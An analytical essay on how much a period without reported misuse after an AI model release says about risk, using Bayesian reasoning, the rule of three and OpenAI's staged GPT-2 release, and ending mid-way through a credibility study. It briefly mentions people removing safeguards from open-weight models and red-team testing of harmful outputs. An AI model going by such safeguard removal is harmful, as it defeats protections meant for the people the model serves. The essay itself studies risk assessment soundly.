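# What a quiet period after an AI release does and does not tell us about risk

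## The argument from a quiet period

AI developers sometimes release a system that they or outside experts have called dangerous. If months or years pass without reports of serious misuse, many people conclude that the warnings were exaggerated. Some drew that conclusion after OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. People make similar arguments about faked media in elections and AI's help with laboratory biology.

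Misuse here means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. It does not include accidents or use that is merely distasteful. A quiet period is a stretch of time after a release in which nobody has observed misuse of a stated kind.

In its simplest form, the argument is that if someone warned that a release would lead to serious harm, and no serious harm has come to light since the release, the warning overstated the danger. People often add that the next warning deserves less attention. The argument assumes, though its users seldom say so, that somebody would have seen the harm by now if the danger had been real. Most of the disagreement about quiet periods is about that assumption.

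In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders of important software. In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, which was also strong at building cyberattacks, for anyone to download. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes what Nathan Lambert had written a little over a month after that release, that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He inferred that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more security incidents but as an acceleration of existing trouble. He considered the warnings of crippled infrastructure a falsifiable prediction and expected it to fail.

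At about the same time, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model significantly increased what malicious actors could do. They work at Anthropic, which sells access to competing models, and Lambert has long advocated open models. The two claims are compatible, because attackers can have better tools for a month without the public seeing a difference.

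### What a release changes

A capability is something a system can do, such as writing a passable news story or finding a flaw in a web browser and turning it into an attack. A capability is released when people outside the developer can use it. How they get access greatly affects what anyone can observe afterwards.

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can record requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and tighten the safeguards later. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which had contributors from some 30 countries, says that nobody can roll back all the copies once the weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*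 adds that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards much more easily than a hosted model's.

The same capability is often released twice, first in a proprietary model and then in an open-weight one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. Anyone counting quiet months therefore has to say which release they are counting from. Mythos was limited to selected defenders from April to August 2026, so a lack of criminal misuse in those months is poor evidence about what criminals would do with such a model. If GLM-5.3 is really comparable, the quiet period for criminal misuse should be counted from its release in August.

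A release also has to be compared with what people could do before it. The 2025 edition of the safety report describes a high-level consensus that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a given risk relative to existing alternatives, such as hosted models or other technology. This complicates counting incidents, because attackers might use a new model every day for work that older tools did equally well. The number of attacks would then stay the same, and the model's marginal risk would be close to zero despite the constant misuse.

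Risk depends on both how often a harm happens and how bad it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a model leads to 10,000 additional frauds a year that cost $1,000 each, and also adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that costs $10 billion. The expected yearly loss is $10 million from the frauds and $100 million from the attack. The frauds would probably show up within weeks. The additional attack would not happen in 99 years out of 100, even though its expected loss is ten times larger. A quiet year would therefore be good evidence that the model isn't causing the frauds, but almost no evidence that it hasn't raised the chance of an attack.

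### Quiet about what, to whom, for how long

The statement "nothing happened" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which harm was not observed, by whom, and over what period.

An argument from a quiet period has to specify the harm first, because the same model can be used for a lot of fraud and no biological attacks in the same month. Even without AI, some crimes are far more common than others. Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), contrasts hacking, which hits hundreds of people every day, with bioterrorism, where the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. A month with no hacking would be astonishing, but a month with no bioterrorism is normal whatever models are in circulation.

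Lambert also distinguishes between kinds of harm in an April 2026 essay, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He recalls that many people expected disinformation to make text models too dangerous to release somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he thinks other bottlenecks got in the way. But he concedes that open-weight image models are already well past a first red line, since people can readily use them to make sexual deepfakes of others without consent. On his own account, then, it would be false to say that open models in general have proved harmless, and the claim has to be limited to particular harms. No large-scale AI-enabled terrorist attack seems to have occurred by October 2026, when the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treated the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of that kind as still to come and offered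 nine falsifiable predictions about how it may happen.

How much a quiet period tells us depends on who could have noticed misuse. With a hosted model, the developer may notice a customer asking for help with extortion long before any victim does, and may never tell the public. An industry letter of July 2026 in favour of open weights, which Willison (2026) describes in *Open letters about AI development*, made this point against hosted models, saying they can be misused or fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that developers of open-weight models cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source. That leaves victims, police, security firms and journalists, who mostly see the damage and have to guess which tools were used. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk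 Management* (2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that researchers struggle to follow how open models spread and what people do with them. Removing a safeguard is not in itself misuse, and some people do it for research or out of irritation with refusals. Still, a lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence that little misuse occurred when nobody is in a position to count the cases.

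GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a verdict can come into doubt. By late October 2026, a few weeks after Lambert's remark about little public evidence, researchers had disclosed a run of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting platform GitLab, and some people were calling the month "Black October". The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. Lambert then wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might have been the wrong word for a costly change in how the industry handles software.

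Whether the quiet period had ended depends on which harm was predicted. A disclosed flaw is a weakness that somebody found, often to repair it, and Epoch's website was a demonstration. As Lambert says of the Firefox case, a criminal would still have to get a victim to visit the site, and finding the flaw is one step of several. Public infrastructure had still not collapsed, but someone who had predicted a period of expensive instability could fairly claim to be seeing one. Almost any set of events can look quiet or noisy afterwards, so it is a good idea to write down before the period starts which harm is expected, who would observe it and by when.

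### Two opposed readings

One reading of a quiet period is that repeated failed alarms should lower trust in the next one. Lambert leans this way in his April essay. People treated open models as extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, and again when it released GPT-4, and "Both of these waves came and went." The principle is sound, because an alarm contains a forecast, and people who keep forecasting harms that do not arrive should lose some credibility. Otherwise they could postpone the disaster forever. Needless alarms can also do harm. Lambert fears that broad restrictions on open models would weaken cybersecurity, because defenders use these models too. He found the case of Mythos harder than the earlier ones, though, because weak digital infrastructure is a more tangible problem than the hypothetical risks people discussed around GPT-4.

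It is hard to decide which alarms failed. Lambert later collected examples from April 2026. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". That is a fairly firm conditional forecast, and the months after GLM-5.3 roughly test it. Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe", and a quiet month is little evidence against that. Other supposed alarms were mainly precautions. OpenAI described its gradual release of GPT-2 as a test case that might help the developers of future powerful models, and a developer can want such a test without expecting the current model to cause a disaster.

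People can sincerely warn about something they think is unlikely. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in each of three independent releases should put the chance that all three pass without one at about 86 percent. It would be a mistake to mock that person after a third quiet release, or to treat the warnings as beyond criticism. Scoring such warnings properly requires many stated probabilities, and people arguing publicly about AI have mostly not given them.

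Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels. They grant that the world has not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but write that "this absence should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". They argue that capabilities are advancing quickly and that nobody can recall a model after its release. Because nobody systematically tracks dangerous capabilities in advance, people may discover that a model has them only after someone has misused it. Waiting for clear evidence of harm could therefore be a serious mistake. They would make the openness of each release depend on a demonstration that it is safe enough.

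Alexander gives a concrete version of the worry, although he is much more relaxed about open models. He expects AI to make bioterrorism slightly more effective before it makes it vastly more effective, so a small attack would probably come first and prompt governments to act. He says the strongest objection is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between those two stages. The quiet period would then last until the large attack. He thinks this is less likely, partly because he expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, but he accepts it as a risk.

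Taken literally, though, the sentence in *Beyond the Binary* is too strong. If a catastrophe would have been a reason to think open-weight models more dangerous, then the absence of one is a reason, perhaps a very small one, to think them less dangerous. A lack of reported harm is some evidence whenever the harm would probably have been noticed, and catastrophes are among the hardest harms to overlook. When Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025, nearly two and a half years had passed since Meta's LLaMA, the first entry in the timeline of open-weight models in Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026). That quiet period shows that anyone who had expected those models to cause a catastrophe every few months was wrong. Someone who expected one catastrophe in 50 years, or none until models became much more capable, has learned very little from it.

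On a more charitable reading, Özcan and colleagues may have meant that a quiet period is not *sufficient* evidence to justify releasing the next model without testing it. On that reading they are right, and their case for caution does not need the stronger claim that a quiet period is no evidence at all. Their case rests on how harmful it would be to find out too late, which can justify a precaution even when a quiet period has somewhat lowered the estimated probability of harm. People who distrust the next alarm can make the opposite mistake and conclude that the next model needs no checking because the last one did little visible damage.

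How much we can learn about risk from a quiet period depends on four things. Detection is the chance that somebody would have noticed the misuse, traced it to AI and reported it. Lag is the time people take to start misusing a capability after they get access to it. A threshold is the level of capability at which improvements go from barely changing the harm to changing it a great deal. Transfer is the extent to which a quiet period after one model's release justifies confidence about later, more capable models.

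## How silence changes a probability

We can use probability theory to roughly estimate the effects of detection and lag. The mathematics is simple, and most of it comes from fields that had to interpret silence long before AI developers did, such as surgery, wildlife surveys and the search for gravitational waves.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks a newly released model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and a year then passes without a report of misuse. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Its most convenient form uses odds:

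odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1, and 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false.

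Suppose a dangerous model would have a 90 percent chance of leading to a reported incident within a year, and a harmless one a 10 percent chance, because people sometimes blame AI wrongly. The chance of silence is then 10 percent if the model is dangerous and 90 percent if it is harmless, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/9. A silent year lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 50 percent to 10 percent. If misuse is so rare or so hard to see that the chances of a report are only 2 percent and 1 percent, the likelihood ratio is 98/99, and the probability drops from 50 percent to 49.7 percent.

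The absence of a report is evidence that a model is harmless to the extent that a dangerous model would have been more likely to produce one. Suppose the probability of danger starts at 50 percent, and the chance of a report is 2 percent for a dangerous model and 1 percent for a harmless one. A report would raise the probability of danger to 67 percent, but has only a 1.5 percent chance of appearing. Silence has a 98.5 percent chance and lowers the probability by about a quarter of a percentage point. Weighted by their chances, the rise and the fall cancel out. If they didn't, one could predict in advance which way one's opinion would move.

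Silence is evidence of safety only to the extent that it is more likely after a safe release than after an unsafe one, so a high chance of a report isn't enough to make silence informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this for red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. Suppose a team's campaigns succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. If the team succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones, even five failed campaigns shift the odds by a smaller factor. Kaur therefore wants evaluators to try their methods on a model known to have the dangerous capability, to find out how often they would catch it. The equivalent for a quiet period would be to check how many known cases of misuse the usual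 observers detect.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) is consistent with this reasoning despite its title, because it makes a narrower point to doctors about trials that are too small. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested 1,800. If a worthwhile difference between the treatments existed, the trial had only a 5 percent chance of a statistically significant result. By the usual convention, it would also have about a 5 percent chance of a significant result if the treatments were equally good. A non-significant result was therefore about 95 percent likely either way, so the likelihood ratio was about 1 and the result was no evidence for or against a worthwhile difference. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data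 were consistent with a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence" to ask first whether there is any information. One of their public health examples, in August 1995, was the possible spread of BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, to people. In March 1996, the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to people.

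Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* raises a philosophical objection from the sciences of the deep past. The probabilistic view treats absence as evidence when finding something was highly expected, yet researchers in these fields appeal to absences where finding anything was unlikely. Brewer thinks such appeals are justified because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. This is a fair objection to a rule that requires a *high* expectation, but the likelihood ratio has no such requirement. If a report was unlikely under both hypotheses but twice as likely under one, its absence is still weak evidence for the other. Brewer's practical suggestion does fit quiet periods well, because a surprising silence is a good reason to find out whether anyone was in a position to see the harm.

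### The rule of three

Bayes' rule needs at least two stated hypotheses. Often nobody has stated any, and people want to know how high a risk could be when nothing has gone wrong so far. Twenty operations without a surgical complication do not show that the risk is zero, even though the obvious estimate, the number of events divided by the number of trials, is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites work in reliability engineering that finds an estimate of zero inadequate for anyone averse to risk.

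In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised a better answer in the medical paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of n patients suffered an event, one can be 95 percent confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains the derivation to surgeons. If each operation independently has a risk p, all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent. For more than about 30 operations, that value is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 100 operations and no adverse events, the bound is about 3 percent, since 0.97^100 is just under 0.05.

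Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None had reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. Even so, the upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. Eypasch thought it premature or even irresponsible to call such an operation "the method of choice" based on a single study.

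The rule assumes that every event is noticed. If only a fraction d of events is noticed, each trial leads to a *visible* event with probability p × d. The limit of 3/n then applies to p × d, so the bound on p is 3/(n × d). If a hospital's records miss four out of five complications, d is 0.2, and 100 operations with no recorded complications show only that the risk is probably below 15 percent. *Upper Limits from Counting Experiments with Multiple Pipelines* (Sutton, 2009), a physics paper on searches for bursts of gravitational waves, makes the same correction by dividing the limit by the probability that the instruments and software would have caught a given burst. The limit is 2.30 divided by that probability at the 90 percent confidence level, and 3.00 divided by it at 95 percent.

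The rule of three often applies to tests of AI models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 trial runs of a model typically show no failure of the kind under study. By the rule of three, such a result puts the failure rate below about 0.15 percent. If 2,000 runs before additional training and 2,000 runs after it both show no failures, the bound is the same, so the tester can't tell whether the training helped.

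The rule of three gives an upper bound on a risk, which is easily misread as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which radiologists try a new contrast agent on 167 patients and see no serious reaction. The known risk with the old agent was 0.15 percent. The bound for the new one is 1.8 percent, twelve times as high, but that is hardly a reason to believe that the new agent is twelve times as dangerous. Winkler and colleagues started instead from a prior, which states what one believed before seeing the data. Their prior had an average risk equal to the old agent's and a 95 percent chance that the risk was below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients with no serious reaction, the average fell to 0.022 percent, and there was a 95 percent chance that the risk was below 0.11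 percent.

The result depends heavily on the prior. Winkler and colleagues tried several priors that statisticians regard as neutral, and from the same 167 patients got values for that 95 percent level ranging from almost zero to 1.8 percent. They conclude that analysts should be candid about their prior beliefs, and that picking the most cautious-looking number can backfire. They had a personal reason for thinking about this. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the rate of false alarms at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that "conservative" figure understated the chance that she was really ill, putting it at about 2 percent, compared with about 5 percent using their best estimate of the false-alarm rate.

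The same can happen with AI. Someone who uses a pessimistic upper bound for how much misuse older tools already allowed will underestimate how much risk a new model adds.

### The expected number of observed incidents

During a quiet period nobody can count the trials, because nobody knows how many people considered misusing the model or attempted it. Counting time works better. The number of incidents that one should have seen, if a hypothesis is true, is

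N = λ × d × F × T

The incident rate λ is the expected number of incidents a year once everyone who will misuse the capability has begun. The detection probability d is the chance that an incident comes to light as AI misuse within the period. The exposure share F is the fraction of eventual misusers who have begun, averaged over the period. It is low soon after a release, and a later section derives it from how fast people take up a capability. T is the length of the period in years. If a hypothesis implies 12 incidents a year in the long run, half of them come to light within the period, and half of the eventual misusers were active on average, then the expected number of reports in six months is 12 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5.

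If incidents are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^(−N), where e is about 2.718. Sutton derives this by cutting the period into many short slices. If N is 2 over a year, the chance of a report on any given day is about 2/365, and the chance of 365 days without one is about 13.5 percent, which matches e^(−2). The chance of silence is 90 percent when N is 0.1, 37 percent when N is 1, and 5 percent when N is 3. The last figure again gives the rule of three, so after T silent years one can be 95 percent confident that λ is at most 3/(d × F × T).

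Wildlife managers use the same mathematics to decide when an invasive snake is gone. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* considers a sparse population of five snakes per square kilometre. A search of about six kilometres has a 1.7 percent chance of finding any snakes, while a search of about 1,500 kilometres has a 98.7 percent chance. The expected number of finds rises from about 0.02 to more than 4. Finding no snakes would therefore mean much only after the long search.

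Two hypotheses about a released model show how the factors work together. Under the high-rate hypothesis, the model leads to 2 incidents a year, and under the low-rate hypothesis, it leads to 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely at first, and then a year passes in silence.

| Conditions during the silent year | N if the rate is high | N if the rate is low | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the high rate afterwards |
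|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident seen, all misusers active (d = 1, F = 1) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 13% |
| One incident in five seen (d = 0.2, F = 1) | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 41% |
| One in five seen, a quarter of misusers active on average (d = 0.2, F = 0.25) | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.91 | 48% |

The likelihood ratio is e^(−N) for the high rate divided by e^(−N) for the low rate, so it depends only on the difference between the two values of N. With perfect detection and immediate adoption, a silent year is substantial evidence for the low rate. With values of d and F that look more realistic, it is almost no evidence. Under the conditions in the last row, the 95 percent bound after a silent year still allows as many as 60 incidents a year in the long run.

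The starting odds matter too. Under the best conditions in the table, someone who began with a 10 percent probability for the high rate should end below 2 percent, but someone who began at 90 percent should still be at 57 percent. A quiet period can therefore shift both sides' odds in an argument about AI by the same factor and still leave them disagreeing, even if both update correctly on the same year.

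The formula also helps in assessing Lambert's remark about the quiet month after GLM-5.3. A very pessimistic forecast would be that such a model leads to an average of one crippling attack on infrastructure a month. Assuming nobody could overlook such an attack, the chance of a quiet month under this forecast would have been 37 percent if every eventual attacker had started on the first day, and 78 percent if on average only a quarter of them had been active during the month. One quiet month was therefore weak evidence even against this forecast, and weaker still against milder ones.

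### Rare disasters

Now suppose the two hypotheses concern a catastrophe, with one event in 100 years under the worse hypothesis and one in 1,000 years under the better. Detection is perfect and all the potential attackers are active from the start. The expected number of events in a year is 0.01 or 0.001, so a silent year is nearly certain under both hypotheses. From even odds, it lowers the probability of the worse hypothesis only to about 49.8 percent. Ten silent years lower it to about 48 percent, and a silent century to about 29 percent. Better monitoring can't help, since d is already 1.

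A disaster in the first year, however, would raise the probability of the worse hypothesis from 50 to 91 percent. When a harm is rare, its occurrence changes the probability much more than a quiet year does. When a harm is common, silence can be the stronger evidence. In the example with 2 incidents or 0.1 incidents a year, and with perfect detection, a quiet year would lower the probability of the high-rate hypothesis from 50 to 13 percent, while exactly one incident would raise it only to 75 percent.

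Kaur found the same reversal in safety tests. The calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to give harmful answers at some rate or at half that rate, and that a test of 520 prompts produces none. If the two rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, this result lowers the probability that the model is the worse one from 50 percent to about 7 percent. At 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the probability falls only to about 44 percent, and at 0.01 and 0.005 percent, to a little over 49 percent. At the highest of these rates, even one harmful answer in 520 is reassuring, because the worse model should have given about five. Kaur concludes that current tests are adequate for frequent kinds of harmful output but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

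Laboratories can partly get around the problem by making rare failures common. The ALE method pushes a model back towards a less safe version of itself, measures how often that version fails, and uses that rate to calculate how often the original model would fail. Researchers can't do this with terrorism, but they can study the steps that lead up to an attack, such as laboratory work, where they can observe many attempts.

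### Clusters, blind spots and rising rates

The formula e^(−N) rests on assumptions that real misuse probably violates, most obviously that incidents are independent. One criminal group with a working method may strike ten times in a month and then stop, or instructions may spread through a forum and prompt a wave of copycat incidents. Suppose the high rate of 2 incidents a year consists of campaigns of ten incidents each, so that a campaign begins on average once in five years. The chance of a silent year then rises from 14 percent to 82 percent. If the low rate of 0.1 incidents a year also comes in campaigns of ten, a silent year with perfect detection lowers the probability of the high-rate hypothesis only to 45 percent, compared with 13 percent for independent incidents.

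Clustering weakens the evidence from silence less when detection is poor, provided that observers have a separate chance of noticing each incident. If they notice one incident in five, they have an 89 percent chance of noticing at least one in a cluster of ten. After a silent year, the probability of the high-rate hypothesis is then 46 percent, not much above the 41 percent for independent incidents with the same detection rate.

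AI failures seem to cluster, at least in tests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested several models on each prompt three times. No failures occurred in 81.7 percent of prompt-model pairs, while a small minority of pairs accounted for most of the failures, with some prompts failing all three times. A tester who left out those prompts would have thought the models much safer than they were. Kaur gives a standard correction for clustering, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With clusters of 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1, a test of 520 prompts provides about as much information as 150 independent prompts. The correction is approximate, but any positive correlation makes a clean result more likely than the simple formula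 implies.

Uncertainty about d is, I think the numbers show, an even bigger problem over long periods.

 

Suppose observers are equally likely to notice 40 percent of incidents or none. The average value of d is then 0.2, as in the table, but putting that average into the formula gives the wrong answer. If d were known to be 0.2, ten silent years would lower the probability of the high-rate hypothesis from 50 percent to about 2 percent. If d could instead be either 0.4 or zero, they lower it only to about 37 percent, and no length of silence takes it below about 36 percent. This is because silence is also evidence that the observers notice nothing, and ten years of it raises the probability of that from 50 to 75 percent.

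Field biologists have to decide how many blank surveys are enough to conclude that a species is absent. *Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes* calculates that seven blank surveys give 95 percent confidence that a site has no snakes if each survey has a 33 percent chance of finding them, and that 15 are needed if the chance is 19 percent. Because the 19 percent figure is uncertain, the number needed could be anywhere from 7 to 30. *Using historical dip net data to infer absence of flatwoods salamanders* found that the larvae are nearly impossible to detect in drought years. No number of surveys within a single year could therefore reliably achieve a 95 percent chance of detection, but surveys in several different years could. Similarly, ten newspapers that all rely on the same police statements do not provide ten independent chances of noticing misuse.

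For AI incidents, d is uncertain and varies between incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that incident databases depend on media coverage, miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large English-speaking companies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers an absence of AI incidents as a condition for relaxing a treaty, and rates it high for verifiability but only medium for accuracy. The high verifiability rating makes sense if the condition is an absence of *reports*, but it would be much harder to verify that no incidents had occurred.

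Detection can also change during a quiet period. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) warns that growth in recorded incidents is not the same as growth in actual incidents, because coverage, reporting biases and collection methods affect the totals. Recorded incidents can likewise fall when journalists lose interest or a database changes its rules, even if actual incidents do not.

Finally, λ may rise. Suppose the expected number of incidents is 0.05 in the first year and doubles every year after that, as models improve or become cheaper to use. The first three years then have a 70 percent chance of being silent, even with perfect detection. The next three have 2.8 expected incidents and only a 6 percent chance of being silent. With yearly doubling, each year has more expected incidents than all the earlier years combined, so a quiet record always comes mostly from safer years.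 After three silent years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one incident a year, but that bound applies to the average past rate. In this example, the rate exceeds it in the sixth year. The past would be an even poorer guide if the rate jumped at some level of capability, a possibility the biology trials bear on.

### Harms for which silence is strong evidence

Silence is strong evidence against harms that would be frequent, visible and quick to begin. Suppose someone forecasts that a new voice-cloning tool will lead to 200 frauds a year of a kind nobody has seen before. Suppose also that observers would trace 30 percent of these frauds to the tool, and that on average half of the eventual fraudsters would be active during the first three months. The forecast then implies 7.5 reports in those months, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 1,800. If the only alternative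 is that the tool leads to no such frauds, even someone who began 99 percent sure of the forecast should be only about 5 percent sure after one quiet quarter.

That conclusion is only as reliable as the assumed values of d and F. If both are half as large as assumed, the forecast implies fewer than two reports on average, and the chance of seeing none is 15 percent.

Common crimes add a further complication because they happen without the AI release too. Sutton's formula includes a term for background events, which instruments would register even without what the physicists are looking for. If police already record 400 similar frauds a year, chance alone typically moves the annual count by about 20 in either direction, so ten more would be hard to detect. For such crimes, silence means a count that doesn't rise, which is good evidence only against an increase large enough to stand out from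 that variation.

How much silence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100, which requires the two values of N to differ by about 4.6. The quiet quarter in the fraud example is more than enough. Distinguishing 2 incidents a year from 0.1 would take about two and a half silent years with perfect detection, and about twelve if observers see one incident in five. Distinguishing a disaster that happens once in 100 years from one that happens once in 1,000 would take about 500 silent years with perfect detection.

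## What OpenAI watched for after releasing GPT-2

The release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a rare case in which a developer named the misuse it feared, looked for it over nine months and published what it found. Many people remember it as a false alarm. OpenAI's reports are detailed enough to show whom its staff could observe, and therefore how strongly the quiet period counts as evidence against the original warning.

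### The decision to withhold the model

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence or two with a page or more of fairly coherent prose. But only about half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

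OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights), along with the training data and training code. It published only a version about a twelfth of the size. Its staff could imagine people using the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or money). People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would make it cheap enough to do at scale.

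OpenAI gave no probabilities or dates in its warning, so it is hard to judge whether the warning was accurate. It wrote that it was "not sure" that withholding the full model was "the right decision today", and it knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. It mainly hoped to gain time for a discussion about publishing risky research.

### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions of GPT-2 and checking for trouble after each one.

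| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Published with it | Time in public by the November report |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Announcement and technical paper | About nine months |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, a simple detector | About six months |
| August | 774 million | First report on social impacts, a template agreement for sharing models | About three months |
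| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a better detector | None |

The last column matters most. When OpenAI reported in November that it had seen little misuse, only OpenAI and selected partners had had access to the version it was most worried about. In May, OpenAI had judged the risk of misuse from the 355-million-parameter version to be substantially lower than from the full model, so six months with little sign of misuse of the smaller model could provide little evidence about the larger one.

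In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it intended to release the full model a few months later, but that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. For this to happen, someone would have had to download the model, build something harmful with it and be detected, all within about three months.

### Whom the monitors could see

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by OpenAI staff, describes how the company monitored for misuse of GPT-2. OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence, and looked at demonstrations of what misusers might build.

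OpenAI sorted potential misusers into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill or money, some ideologically motivated and some just curious. The middle tier consisted of people who could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a tool for flooding websites with spam. The top tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, which are highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored hackers.

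In the forums, OpenAI found people talking about misusing GPT-2, and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to the press coverage in February, and noted that the people involved showed little understanding of the technology. The talk had declined by the mid-May release. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had started writing the code.

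The decline in talk is weaker evidence than it looks, because until mid-May the only version anyone could download from OpenAI was the smallest. Some amateurs lost interest in a weak model after the headlines stopped, which suggests they weren't very determined, but we can't infer from that how they would have reacted to a good one.

OpenAI also looked mostly for evidence that people were preparing to misuse GPT-2. Its staff treated public discussion as an early sign of what people might be developing in private. Some communities plan harassment campaigns in public, so this approach makes sense for them. It works badly for professional spammers, who have no reason to show anyone their code, and hardly works at all for intelligence services.

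Solaiman and colleagues thought that the top tier was the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2, and that it was also the hardest to observe. OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking such groups, and left that to governments and specialised companies. It did report that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but it did not name them or say what they were trying to do. The experiments show that some of the actors OpenAI could barely observe were already interested in these models, but they are not evidence of misuse, because a government might test such a model in order to defend against it.

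In its November blog post, OpenAI summarized these findings as "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It cautioned that "we cannot be aware of all threats" and that motivated people could replicate language models without waiting for a release. It also expected misuse to become more likely if the models' output became more reliable and coherent.

### What the partners tested

OpenAI got some idea of what people intended to do with GPT-2 by monitoring forums. It also gave four research institutions access to the larger versions to find out what people could do with them. Two of the resulting studies are directly relevant to the feared misuse.

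Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch measured how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. Each of the three larger versions generated 300 stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar clutter, but nobody picked out the best stories. About 200 people per version read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

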